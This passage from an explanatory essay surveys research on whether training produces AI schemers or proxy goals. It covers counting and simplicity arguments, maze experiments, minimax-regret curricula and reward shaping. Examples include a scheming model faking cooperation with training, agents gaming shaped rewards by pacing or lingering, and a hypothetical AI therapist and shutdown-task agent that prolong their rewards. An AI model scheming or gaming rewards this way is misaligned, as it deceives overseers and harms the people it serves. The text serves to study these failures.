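The best-known objection is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Belrose and Pope (2024). They point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. For example, a network might learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so nearly every function that fits the examples gets almost all of the other problems wrong. If we went by the number of functions, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, yet such networks do generalise. Training can also reach bad solutions.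 Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. Those networks had weights quite close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post that makes a similar case, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint. A "random chord" has no definite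 meaning until someone specifies how to draw it, and the same is true of a "random goal".

Defenders reply that the overfitting example counts the wrong things. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A shorter description leaves more of the available bits free to take any value, so a larger number of complete programs match it. Another commenter says that, similarly, more of a network's possible weight settings implement a simpler function. Someone who counts weight settings instead of functions therefore has no reason to expect overfitting. λ captures essentially the same thing, since a simple solution has more room around it.

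The reply saves the counting argument but leaves it with little independent force. One critic in the same discussion asks what the counting adds if simplicity supplies the weights. The critic points to CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the failure. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned something close to the intended one. Byrnes replies that such agents are far too limited to scheme. Almost every goal fits the training data only if the agent can scheme.

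In a similar disagreement under the 2026 post, one commenter argues that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of dividing them up. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and draws an analogy with evolution. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced legs easily. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, which seems right. Counting can show that a wrong goal is possible and consistent with the data, but estimating its probability requires a measure of how training selects among goals, and nobody has such a measure for large models.

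Successful generalisation does not rule out ordinary proxy goals. A corner-seeking mouse generalises by the standard of the addition example, because it does well in thousands of mazes it has never seen, as long as the cheese is in the corner.

### Simplicity against speed

Carlsmith also considers a direct argument from simplicity. A schemer can have any of a vast range of goals, so training can give it a very simple one, whereas other models need a goal that fits the reward. He warns that "simple" can mean that a short computer program could do the same job, or that the network needs few parameters (weights) to represent the goal. Some writers use it to mean "probable in advance", which makes the argument circular. Carlsmith mostly counts parameters, because a network that uses fewer of them on its goal has more left for earning reward.

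Measured in parameters, the savings from a simpler goal look tiny. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. Even that figure overstates the saving, because a capable schemer would also need to understand honesty to fake it. The saving comes from the parameters that direct behaviour towards one concept rather than another. If the model had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits could identify any of them, so a simpler goal might save around 50 parameters.

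Scheming also slows the model down, because it has to work out that it should cooperate with training and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs 10,000 computing steps in sequence for each input. If the decision to cooperate takes ten of them, scheming uses 0.1% of the computation, a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal saves even on the generous estimate. He concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but that both could easily be too small to matter. He also doubts that the calculation applies to models that can store the decision in memory or reason in parallel. In a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, ten steps would be a much smaller share of the computation.

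An ordinary proxy goal that is simpler than the intended goal is usually also faster to compute. The corner-seeking mouse has less to represent and compute than the cheese-seeking one, since it never has to locate the cheese. The extra computation that scheming requires is therefore a reason to doubt that training produces schemers, but pressure for speed doesn't protect against goals like "go to the corner".

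Carlsmith raises a further problem for any theory based on simplicity alone. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, regardless of the path it took, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal available. He finds this implausible, and nothing like it appeared in the maze experiments. The agents there pursued corners, colours, shapes and keys, all of which were related to earning reward in training. Training seems to favour the simpler goals among those it has made relevant.

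### When the intended goal is the simple one

The theory allows the intended goal to be simpler than the proxy, and which one is simpler depends partly on how engineers build the network. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed only the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input before passing the result on. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. They used an algorithm to design other functions and compared the resulting networks.

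In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and during training either half was enough to predict the label. Networks with ReLU relied on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, they did no better than chance (10%). Teney and colleagues then designed one activation function to favour the digits and another to favour the photographs, and each made the network rely more on the intended half. They conclude that the simplicity bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent.

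The remedy was only partial. Networks with the photograph-favouring function still recognised photographs less well than networks trained on unambiguous images, and with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the simpler features. To design the function, the researchers also had to know about the unwanted shortcut and have images in which only the photograph predicted the label. A developer with such images could simply add them to the training data. The experiment used small image classifiers, so it doesn't show that anyone could steer the goals of a large agent in this way.

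Earlier training may matter more than architecture. The mouse started from random weights and had to learn to recognise cheese, which a corner-seeking policy did not require. A language model has already learned concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from text before reinforcement learning begins. As Carlsmith argues, it then only needs to use an existing concept as a goal, and it isn't clear why this should take more parameters for a complex concept than for a simple one.

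In the earlier example, reducing the difference in λ from 10 to 1 while keeping the proxy's regret at 0.005 would make the switch happen after about 1,460 episodes instead of about 19,800. Nobody has measured this difference for a language model's goals, so the example only illustrates how strongly the outcome depends on it. But pretraining also makes proxies easier to adopt as goals. A model that has the concept of honesty also has the concepts of sounding honest and of pleasing the rater. If all of these are about equally easy to adopt, simplicity no longer favours any of them much, and the result depends mainly on how much reward each one loses in training.

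## Training situations that separate a proxy from the intended goal

A correct reward can penalise a proxy goal only if training includes situations that separate it from the intended goal, such as mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalised this condition, proved two theorems about it, and tested training methods that search for such situations.

### Distinguishing levels

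A level is one configuration of the environment. In the mouse example, it is a single maze with a given layout of walls, cheese position and starting point for the mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true return. Every level belongs to one of these classes if C is 0, but with a larger C some levels can belong to neither, because at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal loses some true return there, but none loses more than C.

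A proxy may have several optimal policies. If walls cut off the corner, no policy can reach it, so all policies are equally good at pursuing it. The maze then counts as distinguishing, because one of those policies avoids the cheese. A maze where walls cut off the cheese is non-distinguishing, since every policy earns 0.

The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The proxy is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because it is almost harmless in training but fails on almost every level in deployment.

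Like regret, C doesn't distinguish idle agents from destructive ones. Marklund and colleagues propose a different scale for destructive agents, which runs from the value of having no agent down to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. It therefore measures how much the agent has destroyed of what people already had.

### What rare failures allow

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 covers ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels. It shows that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the training optimum pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than β × C short of the best true return there.

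Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets the best possible return in the other 99%. In the remaining 1%, it loses at most the entire return of 1, so its average loss over all the training mazes is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore fail to remove this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.45.

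If the mouse loses only half the return in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, then making 2% of the mazes like this lowers its average return no more than 1% did in the worst case, where it lost the full return.

Theorem 1 shows that training can end with the corner-seeking mouse, but not that it tends to. A mouse that finds the cheese in every maze except one in a hundred, where it sits still, is also within 0.01 of the optimum, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one mouse over the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they leave inductive bias out of their model. Shah and colleagues concede that the idea of goal misgeneralisation has a similar limit, because it implies that training could produce either goal but doesn't predict which. An argument that training tends to produce the corner-seeking mouse has to come from elsewhere, such as the trade-off between regret and complexity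 that Elliott and colleagues derived.

One of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments shows how much inductive bias matters. The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The network receives each maze as a stack of grids, with separate grids for the walls, the mouse, the cheese and the dish. When the dish had only one grid, like the cheese, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low values of α. Adding copies of the dish's grid made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeking mouse. The copies made the dish easier for the network to detect but didn't change the rewards or the mazes, so Theorem 1 applied equally in both cases.

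### Training against the worst case

A fixed mix of levels lets a rare failure hide in the average. The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is minimax expected regret, a decision rule that they trace to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage. An adversary chooses the mix of levels Λ on which the current policy π has the highest expected regret G, and training looks for the policy that makes this worst case as small as possible:

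min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

A mouse that always goes to the corner loses 0.5 whenever the cheese is elsewhere. If 1% of the mazes are like this, its average regret is 0.005, which training may never correct. An adversary would use only those mazes, raising the average regret to 0.5. It selects levels where the policy earns much less than it could have, which for this mouse are the mazes with the cheese away from the corner. It therefore doesn't need a list of possible proxies or any information about corners.

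Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment. The proof has three steps:

1. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the policy's regret there is no higher than its worst case.
2. The policy's worst case is at most ε above the lowest worst case that any policy can achieve.
3. That lowest worst case is 0, because a policy that observes the whole level can act optimally in each one.

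Neither α nor β appears in the result, so it holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mix. If the adversary only gets within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum. Protection against all changes in the mix therefore requires a policy of this kind, whatever the training method.

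The third step fails if the agent can't observe everything. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse but require opposite first moves. No policy is optimal in both, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the adversary can end up choosing only levels where the agent can't reduce its regret any further. Learning then stagnates even though the agent could still improve on other levels. A proxy goal could survive if pursuing it causes less regret than this unavoidable amount. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps learning in such cases.

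An adversary that chooses levels with a low return favors mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing from these. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its collection for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes. An adversary based on regret avoids this problem because no agent could have done better in an unsolvable maze, so the regret there is 0.

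### Searching for high-regret levels

No practical method can check every maze, so the two algorithms that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested keep a collection of 4,096 mazes and search for high-regret ones to fill it.

Prioritised level replay alternates between collecting levels and training on them. To collect levels, it generates new ones from the ordinary training mix, runs the current agent in them and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. The version in these experiments doesn't train the agent during collection. It then trains the agent on levels drawn from the collection and updates their regret estimates. Once the agent has mastered a level, its regret on that level falls and other levels replace that one in the collection.

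ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds a third activity. After each round of training on stored levels, it makes altered copies of them and keeps the copies with high regret. In the maze experiments, it made 12 small random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. ACCEL can therefore turn one high-regret maze into many similar ones, while level replay can only reuse levels the generator has already produced.

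To estimate regret, both algorithms need a value for the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of getting it. The first uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level, which requires no special knowledge of the task. The second computes the true maximum, which in a maze with one piece of cheese only requires finding the shortest path. Developers could rarely compute the true maximum for a realistic task, so the second method shows what a much better estimator might achieve.

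### Results in three gridworlds

The experiments used three kinds of 13 by 13 maze. In the first, the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner. In the second, it usually lay on the dish, and reaching either object ended the run. The network's input used six grids to represent the dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Their ordinary training method was domain randomisation, which samples levels at random from the fixed mix.

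| Environment | Random sampling | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Fails until α is about 10% | All versions work at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Works from about 1% | Works at some shares where random sampling fails |
| Keys and chests | Fails until α is about 10% | Depends on how the method estimates regret |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun falls between the thresholds for random sampling. The agents that failed were still competent. They did well in ordinary levels, and in levels that separated the proxy from the goal, they tended to reach the corner or the dish, or to carry more keys than they could use.

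ACCEL with the exact maximum return worked in all three environments at every share above 0, including 0.001%. With the reported settings, it generates about 1.6 million new mazes in a run of 200 million training steps, so at 0.001% only about 16 of them would have had the cheese away from the corner. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. In the cheese mazes, regret-based runs took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for random sampling, because the regret-based algorithms also run the agent in levels that they don't train on.

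Longer training can partly substitute for a better choice of levels. With the dish and an α of 0.1%, agents trained with random sampling gradually stopped pursuing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the optimum and so reduce ε. But at lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

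Average returns can also hide remaining failures. When the researchers placed the cheese in 122 positions in a single maze layout, some agents had blind spots, positions where they did badly despite doing well elsewhere.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate the maximum return from the agent's own record. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and still opens one. Its best result equals its current result, so the estimated regret is 0, even though it is missing two chests. The adversary then skips a level that would have taught the agent something. The agent is especially unlikely to get a high return by chance in this game's distinguishing levels, because they have few chests. The same bias affected level replay, but it affected ACCEL more, probably because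 ACCEL also copies the levels that the estimator wrongly favours.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of a closely related estimator, that it scores a level highly only if the agent has had at least one very good run in it. The paper's alternative estimates regret from how far the critic's forecast at some point in a run exceeded the agent's later results. This worked better than earlier estimators in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the way to the goal.

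Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved, because the critic can overrate unsolvable levels. The method might therefore work less well against proxy goals, since a maze in which the mouse always runs to an empty corner would also score zero.

They also found that replay methods fail in larger environments, because these methods depend on randomly generated levels and random generation rarely produces difficult ones at that size. To fix this, they train a generator that builds each part of a level as it comes into the agent's view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more optimistic about scale, arguing that more capable AI systems should also make more capable adversaries.

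Even with perfect estimates, training might never reach the policy that Theorem 2 describes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the guarantee applies if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. But changes in one keep causing changes in the other. As *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains, the choice of levels determines what the agent learns, and the agent's behaviour then determines the next choice of levels.

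### What the method takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train an agent in distinguishing levels once they have found them. In their experiments with an α of 0, the generator never produced any distinguishing mazes, so the training method had to find them another way. Level replay failed because it had none to replay. ACCEL also failed when its edits couldn't move the cheese out of the corner, but it learned the intended goal when the edits could place the cheese anywhere.

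So the designers don't need to know which proxy the agent has learned, but they do need to let the right feature of the environment vary. They can easily vary the cheese's position, but for the assistant that kept booking restaurants during the pandemic, they would have had to include infectious disease as a variable. Theorem 2 applies only to the set of levels available to the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that simulators and learned world models can make this set very wide.

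Training situations that separate the proxy from the goal can help even when they cover only some of the possible variation. In one experiment, the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Agents trained with random sampling did badly when the cheese could be anywhere, however large the training region was, but agents trained with some of the regret-based methods could find it.

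The second assumption is that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in exactly such unusual cases. A regret-based adversary could make this worse, because it measures regret with whatever reward function it has. If a bug rewarded the mouse for touching a certain wall in one maze out of 10,000, it would hardly affect training under random sampling. But a mouse that went for the cheese and ignored the wall would have high measured regret in that maze, so an adversary with a good estimator would select that maze repeatedly until the mouse learned to touch the wall. A wider search also doesn't help if the agent's goal is the reward itself, because no level distinguishes that goal from the intended one.

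### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If developers can't create the distinguishing situations beforehand, the agent might still recognise one when it meets it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions agents that stay uncertain about which of several goals is the right one. An agent could also hand control to an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent in CoinRun does better when it can ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and a second, the "expert", with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and let the expert choose the action whenever the first agent was unsure, for example when no action had a high probability. This help improved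 the results even when the agent asked for it very rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had already passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

An anomaly detector did better when it used the network's internal representation of the screen, but only slightly better when it used the screen image itself. Asking at random moments was about as good as the detector and clearly better than asking when unsure, probably because random requests often come before the mistake. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for the general problem, in which an agent must learn when to hand over control without meeting any experts during training.

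To find out why the agent asked for help so late, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when to call the expert. They trained both on the test levels, which developers couldn't do in practice. The controller that received the screen image called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal representation called for help 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and it mostly did so near ledges.

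Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. This may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had some influence on their agents. But the explanation is plausible because the network could earn the full reward in training without detecting the coin. Such an agent has little basis for detecting that the coin has moved.

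## Reward shaping and its limits

So far, the mouse has been rewarded only for reaching the cheese. In a large maze, a mouse that starts out wandering at random may never reach it, and without any reward, no update changes its behaviour. Language models have a similar problem. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that a model typically gets no reward while it writes, only a single score at the end, which doesn't show which steps of its reasoning helped.

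Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. *SA-VLA* (2026) reports that, in robot training, rewards for intermediate progress led to faster and smoother learning than a sparse reward. Shaping has limits as a remedy for proxy goals. A designer who knows where the cheese is could reward every step towards it, but a carelessly designed bonus can create a new wrong goal. The kind of bonus that provably can't do this also leaves the regret of existing proxies unchanged.

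### A bonus for every step forward

Suppose the cheese is worth 1, each step towards it earns 0.1, a step back costs nothing, and the discount factor is 0.99. From five steps away, a mouse that takes the direct route earns 0.96 for the cheese and 0.49 in bonuses, or 1.45 in total. A mouse that steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever collects the bonus on every other step:

0.1 + 0.1 · 0.99² + 0.1 · 0.99⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

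The best policy under this reward never eats the cheese. Even when the mouse is next to the cheese, eating it earns 1.1, while stepping back and continuing to pace earns 4.97.

Small changes in the bonus or the discount factor determine whether pacing earns a higher return than finishing. At a discount factor of 0.99, it does if the bonus is above about 0.02. With a bonus of 0.1, it does only if the discount factor is above about 0.956, so a designer who tested that bonus at a discount factor of 0.9 would not see the problem.

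Real agents have behaved similarly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, and a soccer robot that earned rewards for touching the ball and learned to vibrate next to it. Language models may do something similar. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), several studies found that models trained on mathematics often add many correct but unnecessary steps, which raises their reward without making their answers more accurate.

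### Paying for changes in potential

Charging for steps back would remove most of the profit from pacing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a general form of this remedy. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, higher for more promising states. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives this extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states. The agent gains shaping reward for climbing and loses it for descending, so it can't accumulate shaping reward by going round in a loop.

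The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the sum begins

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, and only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

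If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is 0. If the run never ends, the term shrinks towards 0 as long as the potential is bounded. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

In the pacing example, if the potential is −0.1 times the distance to the cheese, it is −0.5 at the start and 0 at the cheese. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 now earns 0.99 × (−0.4) + 0.5 = 0.104, and the step back earns −0.095. The table compares four policies that start five steps away.

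| Policy | True return | With the plain bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.96 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| One step back, then direct | 0.94 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Pacing for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 0.50 |
| Waiting at the start for ever | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column is the first plus 0.5 in every row. Pacing still brings in a little shaping reward, but so does standing still.

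A nonzero potential in a final state can make the wrong ending more rewarding. Suppose reaching a dish also ends the run, and the designer has given the dish a potential of 2. The leftover term then gives the mouse almost 2 in extra reward for ending there, which is more than it gets for the cheese. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 removes this extra reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that designers have to impose this condition explicitly when the potential is learned.

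Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse, that no other form of shaping based on single moves is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma points out that people sometimes read this result too broadly. Other forms can be safe under extra assumptions. For example, one method for episodic tasks lets the agent collect bonuses for exploring but subtracts all of them by the end of the episode.

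### The regret of a proxy does not change

Potential-based shaping does not change a policy's regret, because it moves the policy's expected return and the best possible return by the same amount. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* present this as an advantage, because a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. But it also means that shaping cannot increase the regret of a policy that pursues a proxy goal. A corner-seeking mouse with a regret of 0.005 keeps that regret whichever potential the designer chooses.

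Shaping based on the distance to the cheese penalises each step away from it, but a mouse that stays away gradually recovers what it lost. Suppose the mouse walks to a corner ten steps from the cheese and stays there. Its potential is now −1, so it receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 on every further step. Over an endless run, these small rewards bring its shaping total back to exactly 0.5, the same as for a mouse that went straight to the cheese.

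Shaping therefore doesn't change the trade-off between regret and complexity that Elliott and colleagues derived. Their measure of complexity, λ, depends on how regret changes as the weights change, so shaping alters neither term of the free energy. If the cheese is in the corner in every training maze, the shaping rewards can't distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, even step by step, because the distance to the cheese is also the distance to the corner.

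In the REINFORCE update, shaping turns G into G − Φ(s), where s is the state in which the mouse acted. Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, it acts as a baseline. It can make the updates more or less noisy, but it doesn't change their average direction for a given policy.

### Exploration and the order of learning

This leaves the route that training takes. Wiewiora showed what potential-based shaping does in Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated returns, called Q-values, for every action in every state. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for state s. In both cases, the correction to a Q-value is the learning rate times

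r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the ordinary reward and Q stands for the shaped learner's estimates. For the unshaped learner, the two potential terms come from its starting values. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if they do so by comparing the Q-values within a state, as most common methods do.

In this setting, shaping is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values, which can greatly affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora notes that the time needed to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and moves are predictable. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, where an update for one state also affects others.

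Potential-based shaping could still influence which goal a network learns, because it changes which states the agent visits early in training. Brown and Young found that goals learned early can persist, although the rewarded object in their experiments changed between stages. Shaping could also help by speeding up training. If the cheese is away from the corner in a few training mazes, an agent that learns faster may get close enough to the optimum to stop losing reward in those mazes, just as longer training helped Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents.

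Recent experiments confirm that the route an agent takes through training affects its performance. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms and agents in 3D mazes, first with a reward only at the goal and later with potential-based shaping added. They took the idea from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular aims, and from the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that first explored a maze without rewards later did better than rats rewarded from the start.

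Agents that switched to shaping partway had higher success rates than agents trained with either kind of reward throughout, or with the two in reverse order. Park and colleagues also report better generalisation and wider minima, which are solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. A wide minimum resembles a solution with a low λ, which may make it more robust. But a proxy can be the simpler solution, so width alone is not evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal.

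*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally compared with standard shaping, but was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards. This fits the theory, because a potential multiplied by ten is still a valid potential, whereas raising a harmless bonus from 0.01 to 0.1 gives the agent a reason to pace.

Bahrpeyma describes a finding by Müller and Kudenko (2025) that adding a constant c to the potential can measurably change how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning. In theory, the constant should make no difference because it shifts every return equally. But it also subtracts (1 − γ)c from the reward for each ordinary step, and a network that is still learning may respond to that. Shaping could plausibly affect an agent's goals too, but none of these experiments tested whether it made agents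 more or less likely to pursue a proxy goal.

Many newer methods revise the shaping during training, for example as the agent's own value estimates improve. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee survives if each move is scored with the potential in force when the agent left the old state and the one in force when it arrived in the new one:

F_k = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The terms then still cancel along the run, unless the algorithm stores old moves for reuse and later recalculates only the arrival term.

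*SHAPE* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It treats progress towards a solution as a potential and gives more credit for a breakthrough from a confused state than for polishing a nearly finished answer. It also varies the discount factor with length. The cancellation above requires the shaping and the return to use the same discount factor, so the classical proof doesn't automatically cover this method.

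In other automated systems, a language model writes the reward function. These rewards need not be potential-based, so *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim that they preserve the best policy. A bonus given once at a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best. Bonuses given at every step are riskier because they can favour longer runs and late finishes.

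### Means rewarded as ends

Shaping without the guarantee can do more than slow an agent down. Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which even a small reward for a means leads to the worst possible result. It has three states:

- **The common state** gives a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- **The instrumental goal** comes next and costs 1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
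- **The terminal goal** gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. Suppose M is 1,000 and ε is 1 in 1,000. An agent that always moves on earns 999 per round, and a round takes 1,002 steps on average, so it earns close to 1 per step. Now suppose the designer, or a learning algorithm, gives the instrumental goal a reward of 50 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. An agent that stays there collects 50 per step, while an agent that always moves on collects 1,050 per round, or about 1.05 per step. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

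Their general result concerns reward functions that mix the true reward r with V*, the value of each state, which measures the future reward an optimal agent can expect from it. The mixture is

(1 − β) · r + β · V*

where β is the degree of conflation, and rescaling the result or adding a constant makes no difference. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, however slight, the agent ends up stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, it takes a β of about 13%. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, about 0.2% is enough.

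The example is so sensitive because the agent can't return to the highly rewarded state often, but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only as a step on the way there. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward functions.

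Potential-based shaping could use the same information safely. If the potential is the value of each state under the best policy, the agent gets credit when the value rises and loses that credit when the value falls. The reward for each step then equals, on average, the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues (2024) showing that training on the exact optimal advantage preserves the optimal policies. However, agents did badly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

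The faulty bonus can also arise unintentionally when rewards are learned from people. In a common method, a rater compares two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm infers rewards that would explain the choices if the rater judged only the reward within each clip. But a rater who sees the agent climbing towards a key will probably prefer that clip because of where it leads. Marklund and colleagues show that if raters choose in this way and each clip is a single step, then with enough varied data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, this reward makes the agent get stuck when ε is small and M is even slightly above 1. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

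This seems to have happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward function learned from people. The agent has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level, after which the game ends and it can get no more reward. The learned function also rewarded being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent was supposed to jump up to a window and catch a suspect, but it paced left and right below the window, collecting learned reward without scoring in the game. Sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the learned function also rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they treat as a separate error.

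One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and for longer periods later. A reward function learned from therapy transcripts may give a reward for each short success, but the rewards stop when the patient is cured and leaves. A therapist that maximises this reward would then keep the patient practising one-minute exercises. An agent whose task is to shut itself down could have a similar problem, because rewarding steps towards shutdown gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

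### How experts design rewards

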